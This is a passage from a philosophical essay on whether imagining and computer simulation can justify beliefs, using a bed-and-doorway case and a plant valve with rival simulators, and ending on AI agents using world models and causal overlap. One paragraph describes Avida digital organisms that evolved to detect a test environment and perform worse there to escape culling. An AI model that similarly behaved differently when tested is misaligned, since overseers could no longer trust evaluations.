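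Myers proposes that the justification an imagining can give depends at least partly on how well justified the states that constrain it are, such as beliefs and memories. He supports this with several versions of a case about cabin luggage, which also apply to the bed. If the shopper is daydreaming about her new bedroom and happens to picture the bed passing through the door, she has no reason to believe that it will. If she pictures it fitting because she wants it to, she is engaging in wishful thinking. If she tries to get the sizes right but relies on a hazy memory and a guess, both the sizes and her conclusion are poorly supported. The imagining justifies her belief only if she has looked carefully at the bed and clearly remembers the doorway.

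Kind's constraints and Myers's condition can lead to different conclusions about whether a belief is justified. Suppose the bed needs a gap of 73 cm. The shopper measured her doorway last month at 76 cm, but the builder has since reduced it to 70 cm. What she imagines violates Kind's reality constraint, yet her belief that the bed will fit is justified on Myers's account. Now suppose the doorway is still 76 cm wide, but she has never measured it or paid it any attention. She guesses 76 cm and imagines the rest correctly. She meets both of Kind's constraints, but her belief is no better supported than her guess.

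Myers's condition is easier for a bed buyer to apply than Kind's constraints, since she can ask herself how she knows the width of the door. Kind's constraints explain why the bed may get stuck even if she has a good answer. Myers also accepts that well-justified starting beliefs aren't enough, because a person can start from them and still imagine carelessly.

Dorsch adds that the shopper must also believe she has imagined the scene accurately. Seeing a table in front of a door normally leads straight to the belief that it is there, but picturing it does not. As Pedrini explains Dorsch's account, the imagining determines what the shopper comes to believe, and her belief that it is accurate entitles her to believe it. She therefore needs some reason to think that she is good at imagining such scenes.

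Other critics doubt that anyone can list the right constraints. Stuart (2020), in *Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination*, argues that the proposed ones rule out either too much or too little. Egeland discusses Einstein's thought experiment about the speed of light as a possible example of useful imagining that violates the proposed constraints. He replies that Einstein's imagining was appropriately constrained in the ordinary sense, even if no philosopher has yet defined that sense. This reply protects the constraints account from the example but makes it less helpful to someone who wants to check an imagining in advance.

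Kinberg and Levy raise a related difficulty. They argue that if the shopper follows explicit principles about rigid objects and gaps, she is doing ordinary hypothetical reasoning, and the principles justify her conclusion. The mental image is then no more a source of knowledge than the paper on which someone does a sum. If she can't say what principles she is following, she has to rely on her record of having been right. The first case doesn't refute optimism as Myers defines it, since his definition doesn't require imagination to be a special source of knowledge. The second is harder to answer, because most people can't state the principles they follow when they picture moving furniture.

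The change constraint is especially hard to meet for untried actions. The operator at the plant can check the starting point of an imagined fast opening by reading the gauges and looking at the valve, but she doesn't know what will follow from turning it fast. If slow openings have never produced a pressure wave, her memories and habits of imagination may not include one, however carefully she imagines. The shopper has never moved this bed, but she can draw on her experience of moving many other rigid things.

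### How well people imagine physical events

Kinberg and Levy argue against optimism on empirical grounds. They argue that people are too unreliable at using imagination for philosophers to assume that it produces knowledge, though they don't claim that it never could. Much of their evidence comes from psychologists who study intuitive physics, people's untrained ability to predict how objects will move.

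The classic mistake is to expect an object to keep curving after it leaves a curved tube. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reports an early experiment with 47 students, 15 of whom had no formal education in physics. The experimenters showed them diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked how the balls would move once nothing forced them to curve. For a C-shaped tube, 33% of the students answered incorrectly.

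In 1983, Michael McCloskey and Deborah Kohl tested whether people make the same mistake with a real object as with drawings. They asked participants to push a puck through a slightly curved, C-shaped path. A straight push would have worked, but about 25% of the participants acted to some extent as if a curving push would make the puck keep curving.

Yet in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, another group of researchers repeated the tube problem and found that people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball as it came out. A person who draws the wrong path may still put her hand in the right place, which suggests that she has more than one world model and that the task determines which one she uses. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* defends this explanation for intuitive physics in general, on the grounds that people do well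 at some tasks, such as predicting billiard balls, and badly at others.

The best-known evidence that imagining an action can justify a belief about its outcome comes from Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black's experiments on tilting glasses, published in 1999. The problem involves two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, filled to the same level and tilted at the same rate. Many people answer incorrectly when asked which will spill first, often saying that both will spill at the same angle. But participants did better when Schwartz and Black told them to imagine tilting the glasses until the water reached the rim.

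The correct answer is the wide glass, and a little geometry shows why. The water's surface stays level as the glass tilts, so the water climbs the lower side. Let $r$ be the radius of the glass and $d$ the distance from the water to the rim when the glass is upright. As long as the water still covers the bottom, it reaches the rim at the angle $\theta$ for which

$$\tan\theta=\frac{d}{r}$$

With a gap of 3 cm between the water and the rim, a glass of radius 3 cm spills at 45° and one of radius 5 cm at about 31°. Participants who imagined the tilt got closer to this result than their explicit beliefs about the glasses did, without doing any trigonometry, so the imagining must have drawn on something other than those beliefs.

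Imagining the water could also mislead people. In related experiments, they did as well imagining the tilt as tilting a glass by hand, but they stopped too early if the glass had a weighted bottom. Feeling the extra weight affected their simulation and made them think the water was rising faster than it would, even though the weight had nothing to do with when the water would spill.

Elizabeth Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found a different kind of error in *Broken Physics* (2020). Their participants watched videos of physical scenes and judged how likely one event was to happen, or how likely two events were to both happen. They consistently rated both events happening as more likely than one of them alone. This is the conjunction fallacy, and it is always a mistake, because two events can't both happen unless each of them does.

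The result is awkward for the theory that people judge physical probabilities by running mental simulations and counting how they end. Let $N$ be the number of simulated runs, and let $n_A$ and $n_{A\wedge B}$ be the numbers in which A happens and in which both A and B happen. Every run of the second kind is also one of the first, so

$$\frac{n_{A\wedge B}}{N}\le\frac{n_A}{N}$$

Someone who ran a separate batch of simulations for each question might occasionally get the order wrong by chance, but not consistently. Ilona Bass and colleagues (2022) proposed that people do simulate the scene, but only the parts that seem relevant, so a question about two events may make them include an object they would otherwise have ignored. The operator could make the same mistake by imagining the valve and the pipe but leaving out the backup pump.

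The shopper could learn little from an average error rate, because the rates differ so much between tasks. Kinberg and Levy cite a 1982 study by James Todd and William Warren, who asked people which of two colliding objects was heavier. Participants were right as much as 95% of the time in some conditions when both objects were moving, but when one was at rest they were sometimes right less than 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Psychologists have also found that people make fewer errors on familiar versions of a problem, though people who solve the familiar version don't necessarily do better on the abstract one afterwards.

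In *How Imagination Gives Rise To Knowledge*, Kind argues from the examples of two exceptional people. The inventor Nikola Tesla claimed that he built and ran machines in his mind before making them, and that in twenty years the real ones had always worked as planned. Kinberg and Levy point to his failures, including many attempts to transmit energy without wires. Tesla himself credited his successes to engineers' ability to calculate results beforehand from theory and data, and blamed his early failures on not knowing the principles. Kind's other example, the animal scientist Temple Grandin, designed a cattle dip by imagining it from a cow's point of view. She had spent much of her working life with cattle, so her case also suggests that experience matters more than how vividly one imagines.

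Myers replies that the psychological evidence shows imagination to be fallible in some settings, as every source of belief is. He thinks nobody knows how reliable it is overall. He also argues that pessimism would have alarming consequences. If imagining could never justify a belief, people would be unjustified in many everyday beliefs they base on it, such as beliefs about where things will fit and how friends will react.

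Myers points out that the method the shopper did use is what matters, so it may not help the pessimist to say that she could have used a tape measure. Still, his argument shows at most that some imaginings justify beliefs, and the experiments give reasons to distrust particular ones. Imagination is probably more reliable for the shopper's task, in which a familiar rigid object moves slowly past a fixed frame, than for an action whose outcome depends on momentum or a long chain of collisions.

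### Imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely

Even a person who imagines the physics correctly may misjudge how likely an outcome is. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), the psychologist John Carroll reported an experiment from shortly before the 1976 American presidential election. He asked some participants to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others Jimmy Carter. Those who had imagined Carter winning afterwards thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did. Carroll found a similar effect when he asked people to imagine how a college football team's season would go.

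Carroll explained this by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Myers mentions the heuristic as a case where imagining influences a belief without justifying it. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested the role of ease in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined easy symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine hard ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

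By the definition of evidence, Carroll's participants shouldn't have changed their minds merely because they had carried out his instruction. Carroll decided who would imagine what, and his decision had nothing to do with who was going to win:

$$P(\text{told to imagine Carter winning}\mid \text{Carter wins})=P(\text{told to imagine Carter winning}\mid \text{Carter loses})$$

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1. Still, a participant who pictured a Carter victory may have thought of a real reason for it that she had overlooked, such as his strength in the South, and that reason could properly raise her estimate. But she was looking for reasons on only one side, and would probably have thought of reasons for Ford if she had been told to imagine him winning.

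The shopper fixes the action and the sizes and then finds out whether the bed goes through. Carroll's participants instead started with the outcome and filled in the events that led to it, as Yudkowsky's clever arguer started with his conclusion about box B. An operator who imagines a fast opening to see what happens may learn something. If she sets out to imagine the pipe bursting, she will succeed whether the pipe is tough or brittle, and doing so may mainly make a rupture feel more likely.

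Counting imagined events as observed ones can distort an estimate. Suppose that plants with similar pipes have recorded 1 rupture in 100 fast openings, so the operator estimates the risk at 1%. If she pictures five ruptures and counts them as if they had happened, her record becomes 6 ruptures in 105 openings, or about 5.7%. If she instead pictures 50 uneventful openings and counts those, it becomes 1 in 150, or about 0.7%. These two estimates differ by a factor of more than eight, though nothing at any plant has changed. Few people would add imagined cases to a written table, but someone who judges by how easily examples come to mind may do something similar without noticing, since imagined examples come to mind along with remembered ones.

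In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky warned of a related problem: people cite events from films and novels in serious arguments as if they were historical cases, even though they would admit that the events never happened. Authors usually choose events that will hold an audience, so how often disasters occur in films doesn't depend on how often they occur in reality. He added that if glimpsing a single word can shift people's probability estimates, a two-hour film may shift them much further.

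A novelist who knows a subject well can still put real knowledge into a story, as the experienced artist did with the valve. A reader can learn from the novelist how pipes fail without counting the fictional failure as another recorded case. Similarly, the operator's knowledge of the pipe can support her belief about what a fast opening would do, but she should count that knowledge only once, no matter how many times she pictures the result.

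## What running a simulation adds, and how it differs from an experiment

The operator learns the rupture count by running the simulator. This gain isn't obvious if she should count her knowledge of the pipe only once, however often she pictures a fast opening. The result depends on the log, the equations and the inputs she chose, and she had all of these before the run.

Philosophers disagree about the same puzzle with imagination. Generationists think imagining can give someone justification she didn't have before, while preservationists think it only helps her use justification she already had.

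### Egeland's dilemma

Egeland argues against the generationists with a dilemma:

1. If appropriate constraints don't guide an imagining, the voluntary control objection applies to it.
2. If appropriate constraints do guide it, it provides no new empirical information.
3. An imagining that faces the objection, or that provides no new empirical information, cannot generate justification or knowledge about contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise.
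4. Therefore, imagining cannot generate such justification or knowledge.

Egeland's version of the voluntary control objection is more precise than the complaint that people can picture whatever they like. It relies on the idea of assertive force, which a mental state has if it represents its content as true. Seeing a bed and believing that it is 140 cm wide both have assertive force, but a daydream about flying does not. Egeland thinks it would be absurd if people could learn about the world from a state without assertive force, because they could then find things out by letting their minds wander.

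He says the same about badly chosen constraints, such as the size of a neighbour's garage door or a vague memory of a map that the person knows is unreliable.

Most generationists accept this part of the argument and base their case on constrained imagining. Here Egeland argues that new empirical information would have to arrive through the senses or concern contingent facts the person didn't already have information about. The shopper saw the bed earlier, but she receives nothing through her senses while she imagines moving it. Her beliefs about sizes and shapes already contained what the mental picture shows her about the fit.

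"It is raining" plainly contains "it is raining or snowing", but the conclusion that a bed will fit seems to go beyond what is contained in a glimpse of the bed and a memory of the door. Egeland tentatively suggests that the conclusion is contained in roughly the same way once we include everything that guides the shopper's imagining, much of which she may not be conscious of.

Imagining could still provide new justification without new information. Myers compares imagining to proving a theorem. A person may believe axioms that imply a complicated theorem, but she isn't justified in believing the theorem until she has worked through the proof. He argues that the shopper similarly isn't justified in believing that the bed will fit until she has imagined moving it.

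Egeland replies by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A woman who hears on the news that murder rates have risen has propositional justification for believing it, even if she was half asleep and never formed the belief. She has doxastic justification only if she holds the belief and bases it properly on what justifies it. On Egeland's view, thinking cannot change how strongly one proposition supports another. The axioms supported the theorem all along, and the proof only lets someone base a belief on that support. He calls imagination an "epistemic enabler" because it does the same for the shopper.

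### Replies to the dilemma

Kind's counterexample to Egeland's claim about information is a programmer who learns from a program that contains only what she put in. Kind stipulates that the programmer holds every belief embedded in the program, to make her comparable to someone who is imagining. Egeland thinks this stipulation ruins the example. Ordinary users learn from a simulation because they don't know everything that went into it, but a programmer who already believes everything in the program only sees the consequences of her own beliefs.

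Kind also mentions a baker who gets new information by tasting a cake, although the cake contains only what she put in. This example fits an experiment better than a simulation, because the cake depends on the real chemistry of eggs and flour, even if the baker is wrong about that chemistry or has never heard of gluten.

Kengo Miyazono and Uku Tooming give a different reply. As Myers summarises it, they argue that imagining can give people access to information they couldn't otherwise reach, such as the mind's representations of intuitive physics and of basic principles about objects. The experiments on tilting glasses seem to support them, since people who imagined the tilt did better than their explicit beliefs would have allowed. Egeland assumes that people have access to whatever guides their imagining, but only in the sense that an ideally rational version of them would know what it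 was. That is a very broad sense of access, since it includes people who can't explain how they knew when the water would spill.

Myers's own argument for generation is based on the format of mental images. He calls them "relationally fecund", meaning that once an image represents several things, it can also represent the relations between them without extra work. Suppose the shopper remembers separately where her wardrobe, window and radiator are. When she pictures all three and adds the bed, the picture also shows that the wardrobe door will hit the bed. If she pictures ten objects in their places, she gets the spatial relations between all 45 pairs. A preservationist can answer that the relations follow from the positions, so she already had justification for believing them.

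The disagreement therefore depends on what counts as already having information. If a person has everything that follows from her beliefs, Egeland is right about constrained imagining, but then a student who learns the axioms of geometry already has all the information in the theorems. If a person has only what she can recall or work out unaided, his opponents are right. A reviewer told Egeland that this difference was too small to matter, and he replied that long-running debates about memory and testimony depend on it too. It matters less to the operator, because on either view she should run the simulation before forming a belief and shouldn't trust the result more than she trusts everything that went into it.

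### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has an exact counterpart to Egeland's claim that nothing new comes out. Let M be the mechanism of the pipe and D everything the engineers used to build the simulator, including the log and the evidence behind the equations. R is the rollout. If R depends on M only through D, the three form a chain:

$$M\to D\to R$$

The mutual information between M and the pair D and R can be split up in two ways:

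$$I(M;D,R)=I(M;D)+I(M;R\mid D)=I(M;R)+I(M;D\mid R)$$

Once D is known, R has nothing further to do with M, so $I(M;R\mid D)=0$. Mutual information is never negative, so it follows that

$$I(M;R)\le I(M;D)$$

This is the data-processing inequality. The rollout holds no more information about the pipe than the data did, however powerful the computer. Random numbers don't help, because nothing about the pipe affects which ones the computer draws. In terms of probabilities, someone who has taken full account of D should not change her mind on seeing R:

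$$P(M\mid D,R)=P(M\mid D)$$

In the earlier example, a low rupture count raised the operator's probability that the pipe was tough from 50% to 82%. She hadn't yet drawn any conclusions from the log, so the count was her only information about what the log implied. An ideal reasoner who had already studied the log and knew how the engineers had built the simulator would have learned nothing from the count.

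D also has to include more than the log. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, points out that programmers combine a theory with approximation techniques, analogies and pieces of existing code, and check the resulting program separately from the theory, so a simulation isn't simply the theory's consequences. If the engineers took a friction coefficient from another laboratory's tests, the rollouts may contain information about the pipe that the plant's log lacks. Those tests then belong in D, and the inequality still holds.

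### Learning by working things out

No real operator is an ideal reasoner, and as Roush says, a set of assumptions can contain information that nobody knows. She adds that whatever determines an experiment's outcome is also present in the sample beforehand, and nobody thinks this makes experiments pointless.

Standard probability theory doesn't account for this kind of learning. It gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a person who followed it perfectly would already be certain what any program she fully understood would output. The statistician I. J. Good thought that a realistic theory had to allow probabilities to change through thinking alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic", and often used chess as an example. The rules and the position determine who would win with best play, but the probability a player assigns to winning from the same position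 changes as she examines more moves.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a version of probability theory for people who haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know. A person may know that p is true and that p implies q, and still not know q because she has never put the two together. Hacking therefore treated a statement as possible for someone until she knows it is false, even if a logician could show that it is impossible.

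Daniel Garber used a similar idea in 1983 to solve a problem about old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the shift, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But if they were already certain of the shift, its probability was 1, and learning it again couldn't raise the probability of anything. Garber answered that they had learned a logical fact, namely that the theory implies the shift. In his account, a person can be uncertain of that fact and change her confidence in the theory when she discovers it.

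Computer scientists have since found a way to measure what someone can get out of data with limited computing power. Yilun Xu and four co-authors proposed the following definition in 2020. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods a person is able to use, and let $f[X](Y)$ be the probability that method f gives to the outcome Y after seeing X. Her remaining uncertainty about Y is the average penalty under the best method available to her:

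$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

The usable information in X is the amount by which seeing X reduces her uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, processing the data can increase it, whereas by the data-processing inequality, processing can't increase mutual information. An encrypted letter may completely determine the original message and still be useless to someone who can't break the code. Decrypting it adds no Shannon information about the message but makes the message readable.

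The 400 pressure records in the log are a little like the encrypted letter. Working by hand for an afternoon, the operator could learn almost nothing from them about fast openings. The rupture count expresses whatever the records and equations together imply in a form she can use. But computation can't supply missing information, such as whether the pipes are tough or brittle when either kind would have produced the same log.

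### Two models of the valve

Suppose two engineers have built rival simulators. Model A leaves out pressure waves, while Model B includes one that only a fast opening can set off. Both fit the 400 slow openings equally well. The engineers think such a wave is unlikely in a pipe this short, so the operator puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of A. For simplicity, assume one of the two models is right.

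Before anyone simulates a fast opening, the operator doesn't know what either model implies. She thinks each is as likely as not to imply a rupture rate below 1 in 1,000, so she puts a 50% probability on the real rate being that low. Then she runs A 10,000 times and gets 2 ruptures, a rate of 0.02%. A model whose rate was 1 in 1,000 or higher would produce so few ruptures less than 0.3% of the time, so she can be practically sure that A's rate is below that. Her probability that the real rate is below 1 in 1,000 rises to

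$$0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.5=0.95$$

Next she runs B, and the pipe bursts in 5% of the runs. Her probability, which had risen from 50% to 95%, falls to 90%, although nobody has touched the valve. Good, Hacking and Garber had this kind of learning in mind, and it is a good reason to run both models.

Further runs add very little. The sampling error in a simulated rate p after n independent runs is roughly

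$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For model A, with a rupture rate of 0.02%, the standard error is about 0.014 percentage points after 10,000 runs and 0.0014 after 1,000,000. The operator now knows A's rupture rate ten times more precisely, but the odds between A and B are still 9 to 1. A's program leaves out the wave, so its runs would give the same counts whether or not real fast openings cause one, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

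If B is right, A's model error is nearly 5 percentage points, about 350 times the sampling error of the first 10,000 runs and about 3,500 times that of the million runs. An engineer who reported A's rate with only its sampling error would seem to have a very precise answer, and the extra runs would make it seem even more precise without reducing the model error. The operator's overall risk estimate has to allow for both models.

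Now suppose she carries out 50 real fast openings and the pipe holds every time. Under A, the probability of this is $0.9998^{50}$, or about 99%. Under B it is $0.95^{50}$, or about 7.7%. Her probability for B becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.95^{50}}{0.1\times 0.95^{50}+0.9\times 0.9998^{50}}\approx 0.0086$$

The probability of B has fallen from 10% to just under 1%. A rupture on the first fast opening would have been more informative. It would have raised the probability of B from 10% to about 97%, because a rupture is 250 times as probable under B as under A.

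| What the operator does | Sampling error in A's rate (percentage points) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs A 10,000 times | 0.014 | 10% |
| Runs A 1,000,000 times | 0.0014 | 10% |
| Then opens the real valve fast 50 times without a rupture | 0.0014 | 0.9% |
| Instead sees the pipe burst on the first real fast opening | 0.0014 | 97% |

The real openings are dangerous, though. Given her odds, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 50 would burst the pipe. Simulation can help her find a safer test. Suppose she runs both models at half speed, and A predicts a peak pressure of 12 bar while B predicts 15. If the gauge's readings scatter around the true pressure with a standard deviation of 1 bar, a reading of 12 from a real half-speed opening is about 90 times as probable under A as under B. One such reading would reduce her probability for B to about 0.1%. That evidence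 against B would come from the gauge, not the simulations. And if real waves start only above half speed, which neither model allows for, the test would miss them.

Running the models can also change the odds in the way Garber described, if it reveals something in the old data that nobody had noticed. Suppose an engineer runs B for slow openings in finer detail and finds that it usually predicts a faint ringing in the pressure, which A rarely does. He then checks the log and finds the ringing. If the ringing has a probability of 80% under B and 20% under A, finding it raises the probability of B from 10% to about 31%. The original claim that both models fitted the log equally well was wrong, and repeating A's fast openings would never have revealed the mistake.

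### Whether a simulation is an experiment

Scientists often call simulations "computer experiments", and some philosophers, including Norton and Suppe, have taken the phrase literally. Beisbart (2017) argues in *Are computer simulations experiments?* that this is a mistake. On his account, an experimenter must intervene on a system and observe that same system, mainly to learn how it reacts. A potter handles clay and watches it, but she isn't normally experimenting, because her main aim is to shape the pot.

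The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that running a simulation is experimenting on the computer. Beisbart replies that the person running it usually observes nothing about the computer. They may read the number 1.2 on a printout as the surface temperature of a simulated star without knowing what voltages in the machine produced it. They may even have sent the job to a network and never found out which machine ran it.

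Another proposal is that she experiments on the target, the system the simulation is about. Beisbart reads Margaret Morrison as coming close to this view without quite stating it. Morrison argues that the outputs of some simulations should count as measurements, and suggests that an indirect causal link connects them to the target. The plant's simulator has such a link through the log, but the log records only slow openings. Calling the rupture count a measurement would make it easy to forget that no instrument has ever recorded a fast opening. Beisbart objects that the simulator's user neither intervenes on the target nor observes it.

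His main argument is about over-control. He calls a study over-controlled if the assumptions needed to carry it out logically imply its result. In the 1880s, Michelson and Morley tested whether the earth moves through the ether, the medium that physicists then believed carried light. They relied on many assumptions about their apparatus, but none implied what they would see. Anyone who simulated the test would have to assume, at least implicitly, either that the earth moves relative to the ether or that it doesn't, and the simulated result would follow from that assumption.

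Experimenters sometimes know equations that imply their result, as when they study a fluid that obeys well-understood laws. Beisbart answers that they could pour the same fluid into the same tank without knowing those equations, whereas a simulation can't run without its equations. Chance in the simulation also makes little difference. The operator might have got 1 rupture or 4 instead of 2, but with enough runs the rate will settle near 0.02%, because model A implies that rate.

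Over-control explains why a simulation can't refute its own assumptions. But its results may conflict with something scientists already know. For example, a cosmologist may simulate the formation of galaxies, see that the result doesn't match real galaxies, and change her assumptions about the early universe. Her prior knowledge refutes those assumptions, once the simulation has revealed the conflict.

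Beisbart also imagines a mathematical genius who can do all of a simulation's calculations in a few milliseconds. Scientists could use her answers exactly as they use the computer's, and nobody would call her mental arithmetic an experiment. So even if some simulations do involve experiments, their value doesn't come from that. He proposes that simulations can, and often do, model possible experiments. The operator sets the valve speed and reads off the result as an experimenter would, but a modelled experiment is not itself an experiment.

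### Whether experiments are better evidence

Experiments don't necessarily give better evidence than simulations, though Mary Morgan, an economist and philosopher, argued in 2005 that they generally do. Her reason was that what researchers study in the laboratory is made of the same material as what they want to understand in the world. An economist can study buyers by experimenting on people, while a modeller has only equations. Morgan also thought that both methods can surprise researchers, but only experiments can confound them by producing behaviour their theory can't explain. Researchers can trace even a strange model result back to what the modeller put in.

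In *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, Parke (2014) rejects both generalisations. Her main example is Richard Lenski's long-running experiment on the bacterium *E. coli*. In 1988 Lenski's group founded twelve identical populations from a single cell and let them evolve. By 10,000 generations, mutation rates in three of them had risen a hundredfold. The researchers suggested that the same mechanism might produce high mutation rates in wild *E. coli* and in its close relative *Salmonella*. This inference does depend on the lab populations being made of similar material to those other bacteria.

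But the researchers also used the twelve populations to explain a pattern in the fossil record, where long periods of little change alternate with short bursts. In one population, average cell size stayed the same for about 300 generations, grew by over a quarter in the next 100, and then levelled off again. This comparison relied on a constant environment and rare beneficial mutations, and what the organisms were made of hardly mattered. Parke concludes that the strength of an inference depends on whether the thing studied resembles its target in the respects that matter, which calling the study an experiment doesn't settle.

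Simulations can also be very surprising. Parke describes researchers who used a program called Avida, in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for computer resources. To keep the population from adapting, they tested a copy of each new mutant in a separate environment and killed the original if its mutation was beneficial. The population kept adapting. The organisms had evolved to detect inputs found only in the test environment and to perform worse there, so the researchers left them alive. Parke also objects that whether a result confounds a researcher depends on what that researcher already believes. If being confounded were the mark of an experiment, the same study could be an experiment for one person and a simulation for another.

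Morgan could reply that the Avida result, though surprising, followed from the program. The researchers learned something about their test procedure and about evolution under the program's rules, but not whether living bacteria would do the same. Parke accepts that scientists can build good simulations only because they have already learned about the world through observation and experiment. But she objects to ranking a new piece of research by whether it is called an experiment or a simulation.

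Roush agrees with Parke that a blanket claim for experiments fails, and that shared material isn't the reason when an experiment is better. A rubber ball and a rubber tyre share a material but behave quite differently. She nevertheless defends the superiority of experiment for a particular kind of question about the actual world, provided that the comparison is fair. The experimenter and the simulator must be equally skilled, have all the equipment they need, and start with the same background knowledge. The experiment is then better if two conditions hold:

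- The answer depends on some feature of the world that the researchers don't know, and they don't need to know it to interpret the result.
- The sample and the target belong to the same kind, in a sense that gives good reason to expect them to share the unknown feature.

Roush's main example is the scattering experiments that Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden ran before Ernest Rutherford proposed the atomic nucleus in 1911. They fired alpha particles, which are helium atoms stripped of their electrons, at thin gold foil and recorded where the particles went. Some bounced almost straight back. Physicists then knew that atoms contain positive charge but not how it is distributed. The foil scattered the particles according to the real distribution, and the experimenters could record the pattern without knowing that distribution.

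A programmer with the same knowledge would have had to write some distribution of charge into the simulation. If she chose one arbitrarily, the result would mean nothing. If she tried several, she would learn what each implied, as Rutherford and his rivals did on paper, but not what real particles do. Roush concludes that simulation is "always one step behind" in such cases, because by the time physicists knew enough to program the right distribution, they no longer needed the simulation to answer the original question.

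Being of the same kind matters because the researchers wanted to know about more than one piece of foil. They had good reason to believe that all gold atoms have the same structure. Manufactured things can also be of the same kind. Testers can rate a model of tyre by driving on a few samples, even if the rubber recipe is secret, because the factory makes them all alike. But the kind has to be specific enough for the question. Knowing that two patients are both human doesn't show that their livers will respond alike to a drug.

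Roush thinks a good simulation is as good as an experiment if nothing unknown affects the answer. She also accepts that scientists often can't compare the two fairly because, for example, nobody can experiment on a black hole. Researchers may know enough to simulate something correctly without knowing that they do, and they can check by running an experiment.

Fast openings at the plant meet Roush's first condition because the answer depends on whether they set off a pressure wave, which the operator doesn't know. Models A and B each contain an assumption about this, but she doesn't need one to open the valve and read the gauge. She could meet the second condition without risking the plant by testing a spare length of pipe from the same batch, as long as she reproduces whatever else affects a wave. The pipe's length and bends may matter as much as its steel. If the spare is three metres long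 and the real pipe is sixty, the test may be no better than a simulation with a bad assumption.

Opening the real valve can reveal a cause that neither engineer thought of. Suppose the packing that seals the valve's stem shifts when the valve turns quickly, and a leak starts. Neither simulator represents the packing, so neither would show the leak, however many times it was run. The real valve would leak whether or not anyone had thought it might. The operator would also learn from the leak that both models were wrong, though she had assumed one was right.

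One real opening shows only what happened under that day's conditions. If the packing shifts only in cold weather, a trial in July won't show it. She also has to trust the gauge and notice the leak. But what she sees doesn't follow from either model's assumptions, so it can be evidence against any of them.

### Keeping simulated and real outcomes apart

AI systems increasingly have to combine simulated and real results themselves. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents make good use of a simulator when they have one. The agents were built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input. At each step, an agent selected an action and decided whether to carry it out in the real environment or try it first in the simulator, called a world model. The real environment was mostly the actual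 game or task environment, which was itself often a computer program.

Simulated steps left the real state unchanged, but their predicted states went into the same agent record as the new states that followed real steps. In the full procedure, each entry has a tag showing where the action took place. The shorter equations Qian and colleagues use to explain the idea omit the tag, so each entry contains only an action and the state that followed.

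For the interactive tasks, the world model was an exact copy of the current environment. The predictions were therefore accurate, and the study tested how well the agents used them. These tasks included moving around a room, handling objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In a second group of tasks, the agents answered questions about images, and a video-generating model supplied the imagined views.

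Access to the simulator seldom helped. Apart from the GPT-5 family, most of the nine models did worse on average in the interactive tasks when they had it. Performance fell by up to 5% when simulation was available or compulsory. Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predicted rollouts. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the trouble to how agents decided when to simulate, interpreted the predictions and acted on them. Newer, stronger models may do better. Still, the results show that accurate predictions aren't enough if the agent doesn't know how to use them.

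Sokoban shows why the tags matter. A player can push a box but not pull it, so it makes sense to try a doubtful push in simulation first. If the agent does this and then loses the tag marking the result as simulated, its record will show the box in a new position although the real box hasn't moved. The agent may then plan its next moves through a square that the box still occupies. This can happen even with a perfect simulator, because the agent correctly predicted what the push would do but wrongly treated the push as done.

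Losing the labels also makes the record misleading as evidence, just as counting imagined ruptures as observed ones would. Suppose a clerk at the plant copies 100 uneventful runs of model A into the log without marking them as simulated. Anyone who took them for real fast openings would lower the probability of B from 10% to less than 0.1% and conclude that the plant had ruled out a pressure wave. But the runs don't support A over B, because model A leaves out the wave by design.

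The simulated entries are worth keeping, since they record what each model implies and may have taken weeks to compute. Each label should mark the entry as simulated and identify the model and version that produced it. If the engineers later find an error in A's treatment of friction, they should withdraw every entry that the faulty version produced. They can keep the readings from real openings, because those didn't depend on A.

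## When data on other actions support a prediction about an untried one

Models A and B fit the plant's 400 slow openings equally well but predict different results for a fast one. The log alone can't show which prediction is right, because it records only what followed the actions people took. Anyone who uses it to predict the result of an untried action has to assume something about how that action is related to the recorded ones. Researchers in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, have identified some of these assumptions and worked out when they are enough to support a prediction.

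### Coverage and overlap

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, consider a company that runs many similar units, such as shops or vending machines, with the help of a simulator fitted to past records. On their definition, a way of running the units covers a situation x and an action a if the two have some chance of occurring together:

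$$P(X=x,\ A=a)>0$$

Causal inference relies on a closely related condition called overlap. In every situation of interest, people must sometimes take each of the actions under comparison:

$$P(A=a\mid X=x)>0$$

The plant's log fails this condition for fast openings, because the probability of a fast opening was zero in every situation.

Parikh and colleagues prove that if the company decides in advance how its units will act, the average recorded outcome of a covered pair equals the average outcome that the action produces in that situation. If no unit ever takes the action there, the records alone don't determine the average, however many records there are. The two models of the valve show why:

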